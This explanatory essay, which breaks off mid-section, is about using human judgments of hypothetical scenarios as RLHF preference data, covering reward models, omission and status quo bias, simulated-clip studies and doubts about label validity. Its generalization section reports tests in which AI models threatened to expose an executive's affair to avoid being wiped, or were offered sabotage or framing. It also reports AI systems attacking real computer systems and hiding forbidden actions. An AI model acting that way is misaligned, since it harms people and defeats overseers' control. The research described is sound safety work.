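# Human judgments of hypothetical scenarios as preference data for AI training

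## What hypothetical judgments, preference labels and the two biases are

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two things a system might do, such as two replies to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers then use many of these choices to train the system towards the behaviour people tend to choose. They adopted this method because nobody can write an exact rule for qualities like politeness or safety, but most people can compare two examples.

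People usually judge behaviour they can see. A developer can also ask them about behaviour that has not happened, by describing a scene, simulating it, or asking them to imagine it. A person's evaluation of such a scene is a hypothetical judgment. These judgments could teach a system about an accident before it happens. They may also reflect two biases that psychologists have long studied in human choice, one towards the existing state of affairs and one towards doing nothing.

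### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the usual procedure into three stages. In the first, the developer takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people.

The second stage adds comparisons between answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, in which a person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. The dataset stores the query, the preferred answer and the rejected one. This record is a preference label, which is a human choice or rating used as training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists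 other forms of label, including rankings of several answers, numerical ratings and written critiques.

The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. It gives every behaviour a score r, and the scores must fit the choices people made. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

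P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, an even chance. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress.

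Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose answers A and B have scores of 2 and 1, which gives B a 0.27 probability of being chosen. If the next person picks B, fitting raises B's score slightly and lowers A's. After many labels, the gap between the scores settles at the value that matches the proportions in the data, so a 73 to 27 split produces a gap of about 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of an answer's quality.

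In the third stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model and are no better.

A label records which option a person chose but not why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure and from within a particular culture, and that a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The formula combines all these influences into a single score, r. If people choose an option partly because it lets the system do nothing, that reason affects the score too.

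### Labels on behaviour that has not happened

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explain why a developer would want more than labels on what a system has already done. Such feedback is "only reactive" because people can mark an outcome as bad only after they see it. That does little harm in a video game, where the programmer can restart the simulation, but elsewhere some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once, such as a personal assistant writing an unacceptable email, a robot injuring someone nearby, or a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. The system has to learn to avoid these outcomes without producing them, so the reward model has to accurately score situations the system has never been in. Leike and colleagues suggest generating hypothetical scenarios and asking people about those. A simulated video of something no system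 has encountered may miss important details or make no sense to the viewer, so they think a description in ordinary language may work better, much as people learn about bad outcomes from stories.

Danger is one reason to ask people about a situation before it happens, and rarity is another. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Suppose one user cares only about how many people are harmed, and another refuses to harm anyone by diverting the train. They want the same thing when either track is empty or when the current track has fewer people on it than the other. Labels from these common situations fit both users equally well, so a reward model trained on them cannot distinguish between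 the two. The users disagree only in the unlikely case where both tracks have people on them and the current track has more. Reddy and colleagues therefore designed a method that generates hypothetical sequences of events, chosen for how informative the user's answers would be, and asks the user to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

A third reason, which matters more as systems gain new abilities, is that the behaviour may not be possible yet. A company deciding whether its assistant should one day sign contracts can ask people now, but it has no contracts signed by the assistant to show them.

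A single judgment can involve both shown and hypothetical behaviour. Someone comparing two answers about the South African president can see everything they are judging, but someone comparing two plans for reorganising a company's files can read both plans and still has to imagine what either would do to the files. Much of the feedback on AI agents, systems that take actions as well as write text, is probably of this mixed kind.

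### Keeping things as they are, and doing nothing

The trolley case is also a choice between acting and letting events run, and here the two biases come in.

Status quo bias, the first of the two biases, is favouring an option because it is the existing state of affairs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They observed that real decisions nearly always include a status quo option, which they described as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", and tested whether people are more likely to choose an option simply because it is the status quo. In one version of one of their problems, a person inherits a large sum of money from a great-uncle and picks one of four investments. In the other version, a significant part of the inheritance is already invested in one of the four, the shares of a moderately risky company, and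 the person may leave it there or move it at no significant cost. Because the four investments are the same in both versions, if more people choose those shares in the second version, some of them are choosing the shares because they are the status quo.

Omission bias is judging harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, isolated it with pairs of options in which a person brings about the same result with the same intention, once by acting and once by not acting. Their subjects often rated not acting as less immoral. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which pools the later studies, defines the bias by blame as well as by wrongness. The bias can lead people to accept the greater harm. In an earlier vaccination study by Ritov and Baron, many people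 would not vaccinate a child against a disease that killed 10 in 10,000 even when the vaccine killed 5 in 10,000 or fewer.

Most of the time the two biases recommend the same thing, because doing nothing usually leaves the world as it is. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's phrase runs them together. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, pointed out that it contains two separate claims, and they pulled these apart with four investors, each of whom learns that the other company's shares would have left him $1,200 better off:

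| | Did nothing | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept his shares** | Paul thought about switching and decided against it | Henry's manager proposed a switch, and Henry objected |
| **Ended up with different shares** | Frank's manager proposed a switch, and Frank did not object | George switched |

Henry had to speak up to keep things as they were, while Frank's holdings changed because he kept quiet. A person who is attached to the existing state favours the top row, and a person who is reluctant to act favours the left-hand column. When Ritov and Baron gave people choices built on this pattern, they found mostly a reluctance to act.

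### Paired frames

A single question cannot show which of these is affecting people's answers, or whether either is. If people say that an assistant should not make a certain payment, they may think the payment unwise, or they may simply prefer that the assistant do nothing. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) describe the same problem in research on moral dilemmas, where the option with better consequences normally requires acting and the option that respects a moral rule normally requires doing nothing.

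The remedy is to ask about each scenario twice, using paired frames. These are two versions of the scenario with the same two possible outcomes, but the outcome that follows from doing nothing is swapped. Suppose an AI assistant handles a small firm's bills, and a supplier's invoice for $4,000 arrives with new bank details. The details may be genuine or fraudulent, and nobody can find out before the end of the day. In the start version, no payment is scheduled, and the question is whether the assistant should start one. In the stop version, the payment is scheduled for five o'clock, and the question is whether the assistant should stop it. In both versions, the firm ends the day having either paid the invoice or not paid it.

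| Start it? | Stop it? | Result in the start version | Result in the stop version | What the pair of answers reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Paid | Paid | A preference for paying |
| No | Yes | Unpaid | Unpaid | A preference for holding the money |
| No | No | Unpaid | Paid | A preference for inaction |
| Yes | Yes | Paid | Unpaid | A preference for action |

People who care about the outcome have to change their answer between the versions because the question is reversed. People who answer "no" both times have chosen opposite outcomes, and their answers have only the assistant's inaction in common.

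Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use this scheme to test language models. They credit it to earlier work in the same line of research as *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, which gave moral dilemmas to both models and a sample of Americans. One of their own cases involves a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will kill the deer if told to, and in the other, the friend will kill it unless someone intervenes. They define inaction by what the person deciding does, so saying nothing while the friend kills the deer still counts as inaction.

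People who answer by tossing a coin will say "no" to both versions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both just as often, so a count of double noes means little until it is compared with the count of double yeses. The two versions must also differ only in the default. If a payment is on the schedule because the firm's accountant approved it, the schedule is evidence that the invoice is genuine, and a person who answers "no" twice may be reasoning soundly. The version with the scheduled payment therefore has to include how the payment came to be scheduled.

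The third caution is that paired frames can miss status quo bias. In the stop version, the money is still in the account, and keeping it there requires action. An annotator (a person who supplies labels) attached to the present state of the account will answer "no" to starting and "yes" to stopping, which the table will show as a preference about the outcome. To detect this bias, a researcher must vary the existing state separately from the result of doing nothing, as Ritov and Baron did in their choice experiments.

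The pairs matter for training because a reward model fitted to only one version can learn a preference that most of its annotators do not hold. Suppose 100 people answer both versions of the invented payment example. Thirty want the invoice paid, thirty want the money held, and forty want the assistant to do nothing. In the start version, 70 say "no", which the formula converts into a gap of about 0.85 in favour of leaving the invoice unpaid. In the stop version, 70 again say "no", but the same gap now favours paying it. The group is evenly divided between the two outcomes. A developer who asked only one of the questions would train a system to hold the money or to send it, depending on the question, because of forty people who expressed no preference between those outcomes.

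Leike and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues treat people's answers about described behaviour as good enough evidence of what they want for a system to learn about dangers in advance. Much then depends on whether people would choose the same way in a real situation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels on unfamiliar or value-laden questions are either non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no view on the matter, or constructed preferences, which people form while answering. On this view, the question is whether people give the same answer when asked again or in other words. A third view is that these judgments express values, so the forty who chose inaction twice may mean that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Its supporters disagree with everyone else about whether a developer should teach that to a system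 or correct for it.

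## The case for asking people about behaviour before it happens

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an agent learns from a penalty only after it has carried out the penalised behaviour. Leike and colleagues object to this when the behaviour does real harm, and the case for asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour is strongest in those cases.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports how often a standard reinforcement learning agent failed while learning by trial and error. On a platform in a simulated 3D world, the agent gained a point for each apple it ate and lost a point each time it fell off the edge. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. With harsher penalties of 5 and 10 points, the agent never settled on a working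 strategy.

Developers have other ways to protect an agent while it learns. A programmer can write a rule that forbids the dangerous action, if someone can define the danger in code. A person can watch the agent and block each bad move, but Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that this demands too much of the person and fails where a system has to run continuously. An agent can also copy careful people, but as Rahtz and colleagues point out, the quality of the demonstrations then limits how good the agent can become, and the demonstrations include no examples of danger.

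Even before an agent first falls off a platform, anyone who looks at the platform can see that its edge is dangerous. One way to teach the agent this is to show a person an imagined fall and record their judgment of it.

### How ReQueST builds a question

Reddy and colleagues named their method for generating such questions ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as a car's position, the driver's steering, and the car's next position. They build a simulator, ask a person about trajectories made in it, and use the answers to guide an agent.

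In the first step, a program takes random actions in the training environment and records what happens. Reddy and colleagues fit a generative model to these recordings, which assigns every trajectory a likelihood:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is the probability of the starting state s₀. Each later factor is the probability of the next state, given the current state and the action. The same model can therefore produce new trajectories and estimate how realistic any trajectory is. The random actions may lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues accept this risk because one generative model can be used for many later tasks, and they suggest recordings of careful experts and past accidents as a safer source of data.

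The second step must select the few trajectories worth asking a person about. Reddy and colleagues defined four measures of how useful a question is, each a function J(τ) of the trajectory τ.

The uncertainty measure uses an ensemble of four neural networks trained on the same labels from different random starting settings. The networks agree on questions the labels have settled and differ on others. J is the average divergence of each network's prediction from the group's average. If two networks put the chance that a step is unsafe at 90% and two put it at 10%, the average is 50% and J is about 0.37. If all four say 50%, J is zero. The measure therefore finds questions the labels have not covered, but not questions on which people are evenly split, because after enough divided labels all four networks would predict 50% and the generator would stop producing such questions.

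A second measure is high predicted reward, which produces the trajectory that the reward model currently scores highest. If the person marks it as neutral or unsafe, they have caught an error that an agent would otherwise have exploited. Low predicted reward fills the dataset with examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings. Novelty favours trajectories far from any already labelled. This helps most at the start, when the networks' disagreement is still an unreliable guide.

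For each measure, the method then searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The constant λ controls how heavily unrealistic clips are penalised. Suppose the generator has two candidate clips for a racing game. In one, the car spins through a blur of half-formed track, with J = 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.0001. In the other, the car drifts towards the grass at a bend, with J = 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.05. With λ = 0, only J counts and the person sees the blur. With λ = 0.1, adding λ times the log-likelihood to J gives 0.9 + 0.1 × (−9.2) = −0.02 for the blur and 0.5 + 0.1 × (−3.0) = 0.2 for the drift, so the person sees the drift. A low λ therefore gives questions that could teach the reward model a great deal but that the person may not understand, while a high λ gives questions that are easy to judge but may add little.

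The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the networks learn to predict the label. The reward for a step is the sum of the three predicted probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number that Reddy and colleagues chose. In a navigation task they used 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. In the racing game they used 10, −1 and 0, so that the agent would not drive too cautiously.

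That choice affects whether the agent should act or do nothing. Suppose a move can turn out only good or unsafe, and standing still scores 0. With the navigation numbers, the move is worth making only if its chance of being good exceeds 10 in 11, or 91%. With the racing numbers, the chance need only exceed 1 in 11, or 9%. The user's labels would be the same in both cases, so the researchers alone decided how cautious the agent should be.

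The method repeats the cycle of generating, labelling and retraining until the person is satisfied. Because the person keeps seeing the trajectories with the highest predicted reward, they can notice if the reward model is wrong before any agent acts on it.

In the third step, an agent plans with the finished reward model. It uses the simulator to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, adds up the predicted rewards for each, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new position. Engineers call this model predictive control.

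### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation map and a car racing game. They compared it with baselines that used labels only for what an agent had actually done in the training environment.

| Test | How deployment differed from training | Best setting of λ | Measure that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | The agent trained on 5 to 9 and then had to read 0 to 4 | Intermediate | Uncertainty |
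| Navigation map | The agent started in the opposite corner, next to a trap | Zero | Uncertainty |
| Car racing | No difference | Strictly realistic clips only | Low predicted reward |

The clearest result comes from the navigation task, where the agent started training near its goal in the lower left, far from a trap in the upper right. The baseline agents rarely went that far, so nobody labelled the trap. When the agents later started in the upper right, the baselines detected none of the unsafe states and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST detected all of them, and its agent never entered the trap. An early version of its reward model had wrongly learned that moving further up and to the right, past the goal, was good. The high-reward questions clustered in that corner, and the error disappeared after the user marked them neutral.

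However, the task was easy. Reddy and colleagues wrote the simulator's rules of movement by hand, and each question asked about a single jump from the start to any point on the map. With λ = 0, the method could in effect ask about every location directly. The researchers describe the setup as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should succeed and strict realism should fail.

In the digit and map tasks, hypothetical questions helped because deployment differed from training. When the two matched, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, because labels on real behaviour were more useful than labels on invented behaviour. Hypothetical questions had a separate benefit in the racing game, where ReQueST beat the baselines even though deployment matched training. The baselines rarely left the road, so they collected few labels on off-road driving.

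The racing task also showed how hard it is to ask people about images. Clips optimised without constraints were incomprehensible even at high values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real frame and forced it to follow the simulator's predictions. Optimising for novelty then mostly produced clips of the car standing still, because the car was usually moving in the recordings.

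In these experiments, a program that knew the true scoring rule answered every question correctly in place of a human user. The results therefore show how well hypothetical questions can work when the answers contain no confusion, boredom or bias.

### Results with paid contractors

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the program with people. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each, 160 hours in all, in the 3D world with instructions to explore as much as possible without falling. Their 15,000 recordings trained the simulator. One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 short clips of random movement. A second round of 200 clips, made to have very high or very low predicted reward, took one contractor two hours.

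The contractors drew a reward sketch instead of choosing between clips or picking one of three labels. The sketch was a curve under the video whose height at each moment showed how well the agent was doing. When Rahtz and colleagues used the three labels from the earlier study, the agent barely managed to eat one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so very few could be labelled "good". A sketch gave some credit for getting closer to an apple.

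The agent that learned from the sketches caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, including those during training. Contractors caused all of the training falls by accident while exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent and one for an agent that moved at random.

In another version of the world, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward signal. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and hardly did the task. Only agents trained by ReQueST could collect the apples there.

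An experiment by Rahtz and colleagues supports the argument that a system need not do harm to learn about it. They deleted every recording that contained a fall or a collision, retrained the simulator, and collected new sketches on the clips it produced. The agent was about as safe as before, which suggests that labels on scenes near the edge were enough even though nothing in its training showed anyone going over.

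That works because the platform has a region near the edge that is visibly risky but still safe. Rahtz and colleagues contrast it with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until it drops. Their approach also requires a person to recognise danger on sight. They expect people to be able to do this for most current tasks, but warn that a more capable system might tamper with its own controls without observers noticing.

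The ten hours of sketches were human labels, but they did not record the contractors' opinions. The instructions gave the height to draw for almost every situation: 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 10 only when very close, and −10 immediately for being too near the edge. Contractors had to treat the edge as "all or nothing", so anyone who thought going near it was worth a small risk had no way to record that. They also had to draw 0 when the picture was too blurred to follow.

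Neither study asked a person a moral question, although Reddy and colleagues had introduced their method with the trolley problem. The studies show that a system can learn from good answers about events that have not happened, but they provide no evidence about how good people's answers are when there is no rule to apply.

### Reasons for a choice, and the quality of the imagined scene

The method has changed in the several years since both experiments. In July 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues published a version called DROPJ, which drops the slow search for informative clips that kept a person waiting while the computer optimised each question. Instead, a person first drives the simulated car with the arrow keys for a few minutes and goes off the road on purpose. The program cuts these drives into short clips, and the person compares them in pairs.

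The person also gives a reason. If they prefer clip A because clip B is unsafe, the label is 1, so the reward model should predict A with certainty. If both clips are safe but A is better, the label is 0.75. The same Bradley–Terry formula fits the scores, but choices made for safety affect them more. Kazantzidis and colleagues found with real users that these reasons can make the deployed agent considerably safer, though sometimes slower or less safe in another respect. They also found that comparing clips worked substantially better than other forms of feedback given in the simulator.

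The researchers could not replace the user with a program, because the game's scoring rule works only in the real game, not in scenes generated by a neural network. This is an advance on the 2019 experiments, but the users still judged whether a car had touched grass, a pothole or another car. In the simplest form of the procedure, a pair in which both clips are unsafe counts as a tie, and users do not say which is worse. A trolley case, where someone comes to harm either way, would therefore be recorded as indifference. A fuller form lets users choose between two unsafe clips and weights each choice by the most serious reason for it. The developer decides beforehand that a crash matters more than a pothole, and a pothole more than grass.

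A simulator can also mislead the people who judge its clips. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of two clips with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps to reach the goal, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which clip does the task better may pick the faster one, and the label then rewards something impossible. *RENEW* proposes asking instead which clip looks more physically realistic, and using those answers to correct the simulator before anyone labels behaviour.

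Written scenarios can fail in the same way. If a description of the $4,000 invoice payment leaves out that the bank could recall the money the next morning, people will judge a riskier payment than the one the assistant would really make, and they may prefer that the assistant do nothing only because of that omission. Such omissions can be harder to notice than the faults in simulated video, some of which are visible on screen.

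### Questions that people have never considered

Unlike a question about a car on the grass, many of the questions that make hypothetical judgments attractive have no right answer, such as whether an assistant should ever sign contracts alone. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argued for asking these questions too in his post *One-step hypothetical preferences*.

Armstrong observes that a person holds very few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an essay is not thinking about their taste in music or their political beliefs, though they could report either if a friend asked. Armstrong calls such preferences "accessible but not accessed". A developer who records only what people are doing or saying will miss nearly all of them.

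In his formal version, a person thinks with a mental model, a small set of features that can take different values. For somebody gossiping about friends, the features include who is sleeping with whom and who believes what about it. The person's judgment J compares two situations, each described by the values of these features. If the person values honesty, J ranks a situation in which a friend knows the truth above one in which the friend believes a lie. The sign of J shows which situation is preferred, and its size shows how strongly. Swapping the two situations reverses the sign. J covers only the few comparisons the person is currently making.

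For Armstrong, a hypothetical is any short event that causes someone to form a mental model and judge it, such as a question, an email or a television programme in the background. A person's accessible preferences form a map from every possible hypothetical to the resulting model and judgment. Nobody could pose every hypothetical, so Armstrong proposes that an AI should estimate the map. A reward model does a limited version of this when it predicts how people would rate behaviour they have not seen.

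Armstrong calls ordinary questions about matters already settled "zero-step" hypotheticals. In a one-step hypothetical, a person meets an issue for the first time, such as whether a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today should have human rights. Armstrong asks only what this person, as they are, would think on first encountering the problem, whereas some alignment proposals depend on what people would want if they were wiser or better informed.

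Armstrong wants each intervention to be brief, and to be the only one in its period, so that the AI measures people's values without changing them. Real labelling does not meet these conditions. One of Rahtz's contractors judged 500 clips over eight hours, and a person who has answered 500 questions about AI assistants may have developed a policy for answering them by the end. That does no harm when the labels follow a scoring rule, but it matters for moral questions, where the questions themselves may have produced the policy.

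A reader of the post asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that could easily have gone the other way. In an addition to the post, Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expects answers to contradict each other depending on wording and timing, more often for one-step questions than for ordinary ones, but he does not expect them to be random. If one wording reliably leads to one answer and another wording to its opposite, that pattern is information about the person.

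The whole case probably depends on this concession. When contradictions are predictable, a developer can vary the wording and study what stays constant. But Armstrong offers no data on how far the answers vary. Those who think people make up such answers on the spot suspect that nothing stays constant. If so, the reward model will learn the effects of wording rather than people's preferences. Armstrong also leaves for later the problem of combining contradictory judgments into one set of preferences.

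### Whether lessons from imagined scenarios carry over

Even perfect labels on imagined scenarios would be of limited use if a system learned only about those scenarios. Whether it learns more than that is now a practical question for language models, because developers can describe a scenario in words without building a simulator. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the worry with a model that learns to recognise forks. Recognising familiar forks from new camera angles is a mild test, but recognising a two-tined wooden fork from below through a glass table is a severe one. Hoping that a model trained as a chatbot will behave well when it runs large parts of the world is like expecting the fork model to pass the severe test.

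Something like this happened to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace misbehaviour in the Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and contained no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In one fictional test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Other tests gave models the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

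Kutasov and colleagues then trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of invented transcripts and measured how often it took the unethical option in the three tests. They give the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma turns down the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
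| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of correct behaviour in situations nearly identical to the tests helped little by themselves, but adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice data worked as well as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the material, even though the person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk. Training on dilemmas like the tests improved the test results but not the model's performance on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on that audit.

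In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In a related test, the benefit of the documents persisted through further reinforcement learning.

Claude wrote the labels, which matters when assessing the value of people's judgments of hypothetical scenarios. To make the advice data, Claude invented a situation, drafted and improved the person's request, and wrote a reply. It then rewrote the reply to match the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this last step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. No person judges a scenario at any step. Human judgment enters through the general principles that people wrote in advance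 in the constitution and the instructions.

The experiments support the claim that invented scenarios can teach a model to behave better in situations unlike them. They don't test whether people's own judgments of such scenarios would teach the same lesson, and one result gives some reason to doubt it. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the transcripts by their score from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and this did worse than the filter behind the 15% result. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas. A defender of hypothetical judgments could reply that the reward model probably learned mostly from chat, and that asking people about the dilemmas directly would have filled the gap, but no one ran that comparison.

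The three tests also cannot distinguish a model that learned good principles from one that learned to avoid acting. Both would score well, because the right answer in each test is to refrain from blackmailing, sabotaging or framing someone. The broader audit makes the second explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because it does not include paired frames.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible because they cover different evidence. Kutasov and colleagues showed that the effects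 of training on carefully made data can carry over, but they used two older models and a limited set of tests, and said they could not rule out failures elsewhere. Lindsey was describing how alignment training tends to work out in practice, on models that Anthropic had already trained with many of these methods.

If Armstrong is right, a developer cannot ask people about a few well-chosen dilemmas and rely on the system to generalize correctly from their answers. The training would need to cover many more situations, and a growing share of them would be unfamiliar ones, where he expected people to contradict themselves most.

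## The case that many such answers are made up on the spot

Armstrong expected people to contradict themselves about situations they had never considered, and thought a developer could learn from the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues look at the same kind of contradictions and doubt that every answer has a preference behind it. Most research on human feedback deals with how to combine labels, such as whether to average them or fit a separate reward model to each person. Ghafouri and colleagues object that "measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation", meaning that a developer should find out whether the labels record preferences before combining them.

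Ordinary practice assumes that each person has a preference and that the labelling task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often true. Someone comparing a clear answer with a muddled one probably has a stable preference that the label records. They doubt it for questions that are abstract, contested or new to the person answering, and most hypothetical scenarios worth asking about are at least one of these.

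### Missing opinions and improvised ones

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions three times over four years. On some issues their answers changed so much that they seemed to be responding almost at random, according to *Philip Converse*, a summary of his work. These changes also count against another explanation Converse considered, that ordinary people have real opinions that fit no standard ideology, because people with such opinions would still give the same answers two years later.

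Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue while the rest hold none and in effect toss a coin each time they are asked. If so, anyone who changed sides between the first and second interviews must be answering at random, and their second answer should not predict their third. Answers to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business fitted this prediction closely. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know" to the options.

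The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of options and instead construct a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant. In one classic demonstration, people choose A over B but then give B the higher number when they have to put a number on each. A developer would therefore train a system towards A using these people's choices, but towards B using their ratings. The political scientist John Zaller explained such shifts by supposing that a person holds many conflicting considerations on an issue and answers from the few that come to mind at that moment.

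Both problems should be worst when the scenario is unfamiliar. Most people have never had to decide whether an AI assistant should sign contracts alone, so some will answer without having a view. Well-informed people also do this when a question is new to them. People who do think it over have no similar cases to remember, so they rely almost entirely on the description. They weigh the money at risk if the description mentions it, or the delay if it mentions a supplier waiting for a signature. Because every annotator reads the same description, it may shift all their answers in the same direction.

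Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they record in ordinary labelling. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and explained their choices on a second page. Four times per person, that page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants caught only 9% of these swaps. One participant had preferred a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

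Many people will defend a preference they never expressed, so a written justification is weak evidence that the preference existed. This does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The second page showed only one reply, so people had nothing to compare it with. Some explanations still described the reply the person had originally picked, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong.

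### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues write a person's preference between two options as θ, which equals 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if they prefer B, and ∅ if they have no preference. The recorded response depends on θ and on the conditions of the question, such as its wording and timing. A single response of "A" could mean that θ = 1, that θ = ∅ and the person picked A at random, or that θ = 0 and the question misled them. Only further responses under changed conditions can distinguish these cases.

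They propose four checks:

- Put the identical question again later. On two-way choices, a coin-tosser matches their earlier answer only about half the time.
- Put the same question in equivalent words. A person who builds the answer from the wording will give a different one.
- Reverse the order of the options. This catches people who pick whichever comes first.
- Ask several questions about one value, such as privacy, to see whether the person takes a coherent position.

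People who answer consistently but mean different things by the same word will pass all four tests. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, though a clearer question might remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues use the checks to classify responses into four kinds. To try out the classification, they searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange with the same model more than once. They then sorted by hand the 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

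| Kind of response | Cases | Example and the person's ratings | Advice to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no view behind it | 25 | A model returns a greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: assembled from whatever stood out | 14 | A model stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
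| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misused the task | 4 | A model merely repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, possibly unsettled | 1 | A model agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted cases by the content of each exchange, because nobody can observe what an annotator was thinking. They called a case a non-attitude when they could imagine no preference that would explain the ratings. This reasoning is persuasive for a greeting, but it makes the result depend on the researchers' own sense of what people could care about.

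The breakdown by subject also supports the argument less well than the totals do. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk, such as greetings and thanks, or questions of fact. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the kind of question that matters here, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The 44 cases were also chosen for their inconsistency, so they cannot show how common inconsistency is. The paper's estimates of its rate in near-identical PRISM exchanges range from 20% in the main count to 55% in a larger count in the appendix.

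### The same request in different words

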